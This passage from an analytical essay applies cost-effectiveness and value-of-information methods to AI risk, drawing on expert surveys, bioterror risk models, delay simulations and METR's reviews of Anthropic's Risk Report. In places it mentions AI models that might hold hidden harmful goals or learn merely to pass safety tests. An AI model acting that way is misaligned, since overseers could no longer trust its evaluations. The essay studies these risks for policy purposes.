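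More recent warnings rely less on numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that incidents in 2026 and faster progress have convinced some researchers and industry leaders that the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down. But she says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

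Anthropic's chief executive objects to such figures for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of a "fixed, random probability of disaster" because developers and governments can change the odds. He is right, and this limits what a survey can contribute. Someone who answers 5% may be assuming a large safety effort, in which case the risk without it is higher. To value a safety measure, an analyst needs the probability of disaster both with and without it, and a single overall figure doesn't provide either.

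Rankings of perceived risk are even weaker evidence. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and charities rated the likely severity of 33 risks in August and September 2025. "Adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. But respondents didn't give separate probabilities, and a rank can't be multiplied by a loss to get an expected loss. AI could also fall in the ranking because people became more worried about wars. Misinformation, which AI can make worse, was a separate item and came second over two years.

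### Breaking a harm into steps

People may find it easier to judge the parts of a disaster than the whole. Several recent models therefore divide a harm into steps and multiply experts' estimates of the probability or quantity at each step. For a biological attack, experts might estimate how many people would try, how many could make the pathogen, how often a release would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

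Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI built a model of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considered an AI system that helps science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza. He estimated that it would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085) and a value of about $8 million per death, well below the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation uses.

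A risk register could use this result directly. The UK scores the likelihood of malicious threats over two years, so the increase would raise the likelihood from 0.3% to 2% and the score from 2 to 3.

Errors multiply too. If there are five steps and each estimate is double what it should be, the answer is 32 times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but experts who share an assumption about how hard it is to grow a virus will probably all err in the same direction. Breaking the estimate into steps still lets critics see which step they disagree with, which they can't do with a single figure of 5%.

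Loss of control is much harder to model this way, since there are no past attackers or pathogens to start from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still has a similar structure. It argues from eight claims, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" (hidden harmful goals that affect a model's behaviour everywhere) is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these words to mean a 5% chance of such goals and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, which leaves a 2% risk. Another might read them as 1% and 80%, which leaves 0.2%.

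### What a safety measure achieves

Estimates of the effect of spending are the scarcest input. The best one comes from another study of biological attacks, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), by Williams, Righetti and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

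| Situation | Median expert's estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3% |
| AI matches a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The median expert expected AI to reach that level around 2030, but tests showed that a model released in 2025 already had.

On these figures, the safeguards and screening would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year (1.1% × 100,000). If each victim would otherwise have lived another 30 years, that is 33,000 DALYs. A programme costing $100 million a year would then cost at most about $3,000 per DALY averted. That is far more than bednets cost, but the figure would probably be much lower if a typical epidemic killed millions. This is still opinion rather than measurement, and it resembles Righetti's result partly because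 he worked on both studies. But it includes a named intervention and an estimate of its effect, which a cost-effectiveness ranking needs.

For loss of control, the nearest equivalents measure how long an action would delay dangerous capabilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used its model of AI progress to simulate a six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

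Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In Lifland's model, the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the same group's model, in which a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The paper points out that these delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

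None of these estimates shows how much a delay reduces the risk. If each year of delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and shorter delays lowered it proportionally, two and a half days would prevent about 23,000 expected deaths in the United States alone (0.01 × 2.5 ÷ 365 × 340 million). If a year of delay lowered it by only a hundredth of a point, the figure would be about 230. The delay may also matter less than what Anthropic's staff do with it. Six weeks of work on security could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before, but the model would not include that value. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI lost through delay, which have to be weighed against the reduction in risk.

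### Checking a company's evidence

NICE, which assesses drugs for England's health service, has outside academics examine the evidence a company submits about its own drug, and a NICE committee can turn the drug down. AI companies have begun to invite outside reviews, but the rules for these are much weaker.

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic had previously called the risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and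 alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt matters most for setting priorities. A test result that would be reassuring whether the risk was low or high should hardly change anyone's estimate. And if the risk is low mainly because the model's abilities are limited, the rating could become obsolete with the next model.

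Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and drew on much more private data. It again agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can check less of the reasoning this time. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers.

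Companies also give NICE confidential information, so secrecy alone doesn't make an appraisal worthless. The larger difference is that NICE's committee has a threshold and the power to refuse, while METR has neither. "Low" is also not a number that a funder could compare with the risk from a pandemic.

### What would be worth finding out

Value-of-information analysis can still help when the inputs are this poor, because it shows which uncertainty matters most. Suppose a government is deciding whether to make all leading AI companies observe Amodei's waiting period. Every number here is invented. The rule would cost $150 billion in delayed benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The chance of catastrophe without the rule is either 1% or 5%, and the rule would remove either none of that risk or 20% of it. All four combinations are equally likely.

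| Net benefit of the rule | Rule removes no risk | Rule removes 20% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe is 1% | −$150bn | $50bn |
| Chance of catastrophe is 5% | −$150bn | $850bn |

The average is $150 billion, so the government should adopt the rule if it has to decide now. If it could find out one of the facts first, it would do better:

| What the government learns first | Average net benefit | Value of learning it |
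|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $150bn | – |
| The chance of catastrophe | $175bn | $25bn |
| The effect of the rule | $225bn | $75bn |
| Both | $225bn | $75bn |

Learning the rule's effect is worth three times as much as learning the probability of catastrophe. Once the government knows the effect, learning the probability adds nothing, since a rule that works is worth having at either probability. Yet most survey and tournament questions have been about the probability.

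This result depends on the ranges and on the size of the loss. If the government already knew that the rule would remove between 8% and 12% of the risk, learning the exact share would be worth nothing, while learning the probability would still be worth $25 billion. If the loss were $10 trillion, the rule would cost more than it was worth in all four cases, so learning either fact could not change the decision. The case for studying effectiveness first is that nobody currently knows whether the rule would reduce the risk of loss of control at all.

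Real research would be less reliable. A study with an 80% chance of correctly identifying whether the rule works would be worth $15 billion. A study with a 75% chance or less would be worth nothing, because the government would have no reason to drop the rule even after a bad result. This is why METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods matter so much. Unlike a drug approval that rules out further trials, a waiting period is fairly easy to reverse, so the government could adopt it while the research continued. Anthropic's 14-day experiment may show what waiting costs, but it is unlikely to show how much risk waiting removes.

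### Which methods can use these inputs

| Method | What it lacks for AI | What it could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of disease | Deaths and illness attributable to AI | Estimate expected deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks |
| Cost per QALY or DALY | Measured effects of safety measures | Make rough comparisons for measures such as DNA screening |
| Value of information | Agreed ranges for risk and effect | Show which unknown matters most under stated ranges |
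| Copenhagen-style ranking | Costed proposals with estimated benefits | Rank a few proposals against biological misuse |
| Research portfolios | Each project's chance of success | Have specialists score research questions |
| Risk registers | A defined loss-of-control event | Score one using judgement and a wide range |

The CHNRI method for scoring research questions needs the least data because it requires only specialists' opinions. But because it averages scores across criteria, a proposal to prove that a superintelligent system is safe could rank high even if every specialist thought such a proof was impossible.

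A method that has no figure for AI risk has not found the risk to be small, though its results can easily be read that way. Burden tables count only past harm, the Copenhagen panels never considered AI risk, and the UK register doesn't score loss of control as an acute risk. By contrast, the very low estimate for asteroid risk is based on evidence, because astronomers have searched the sky for dangerous asteroids and geologists have dated the craters of earlier impacts.
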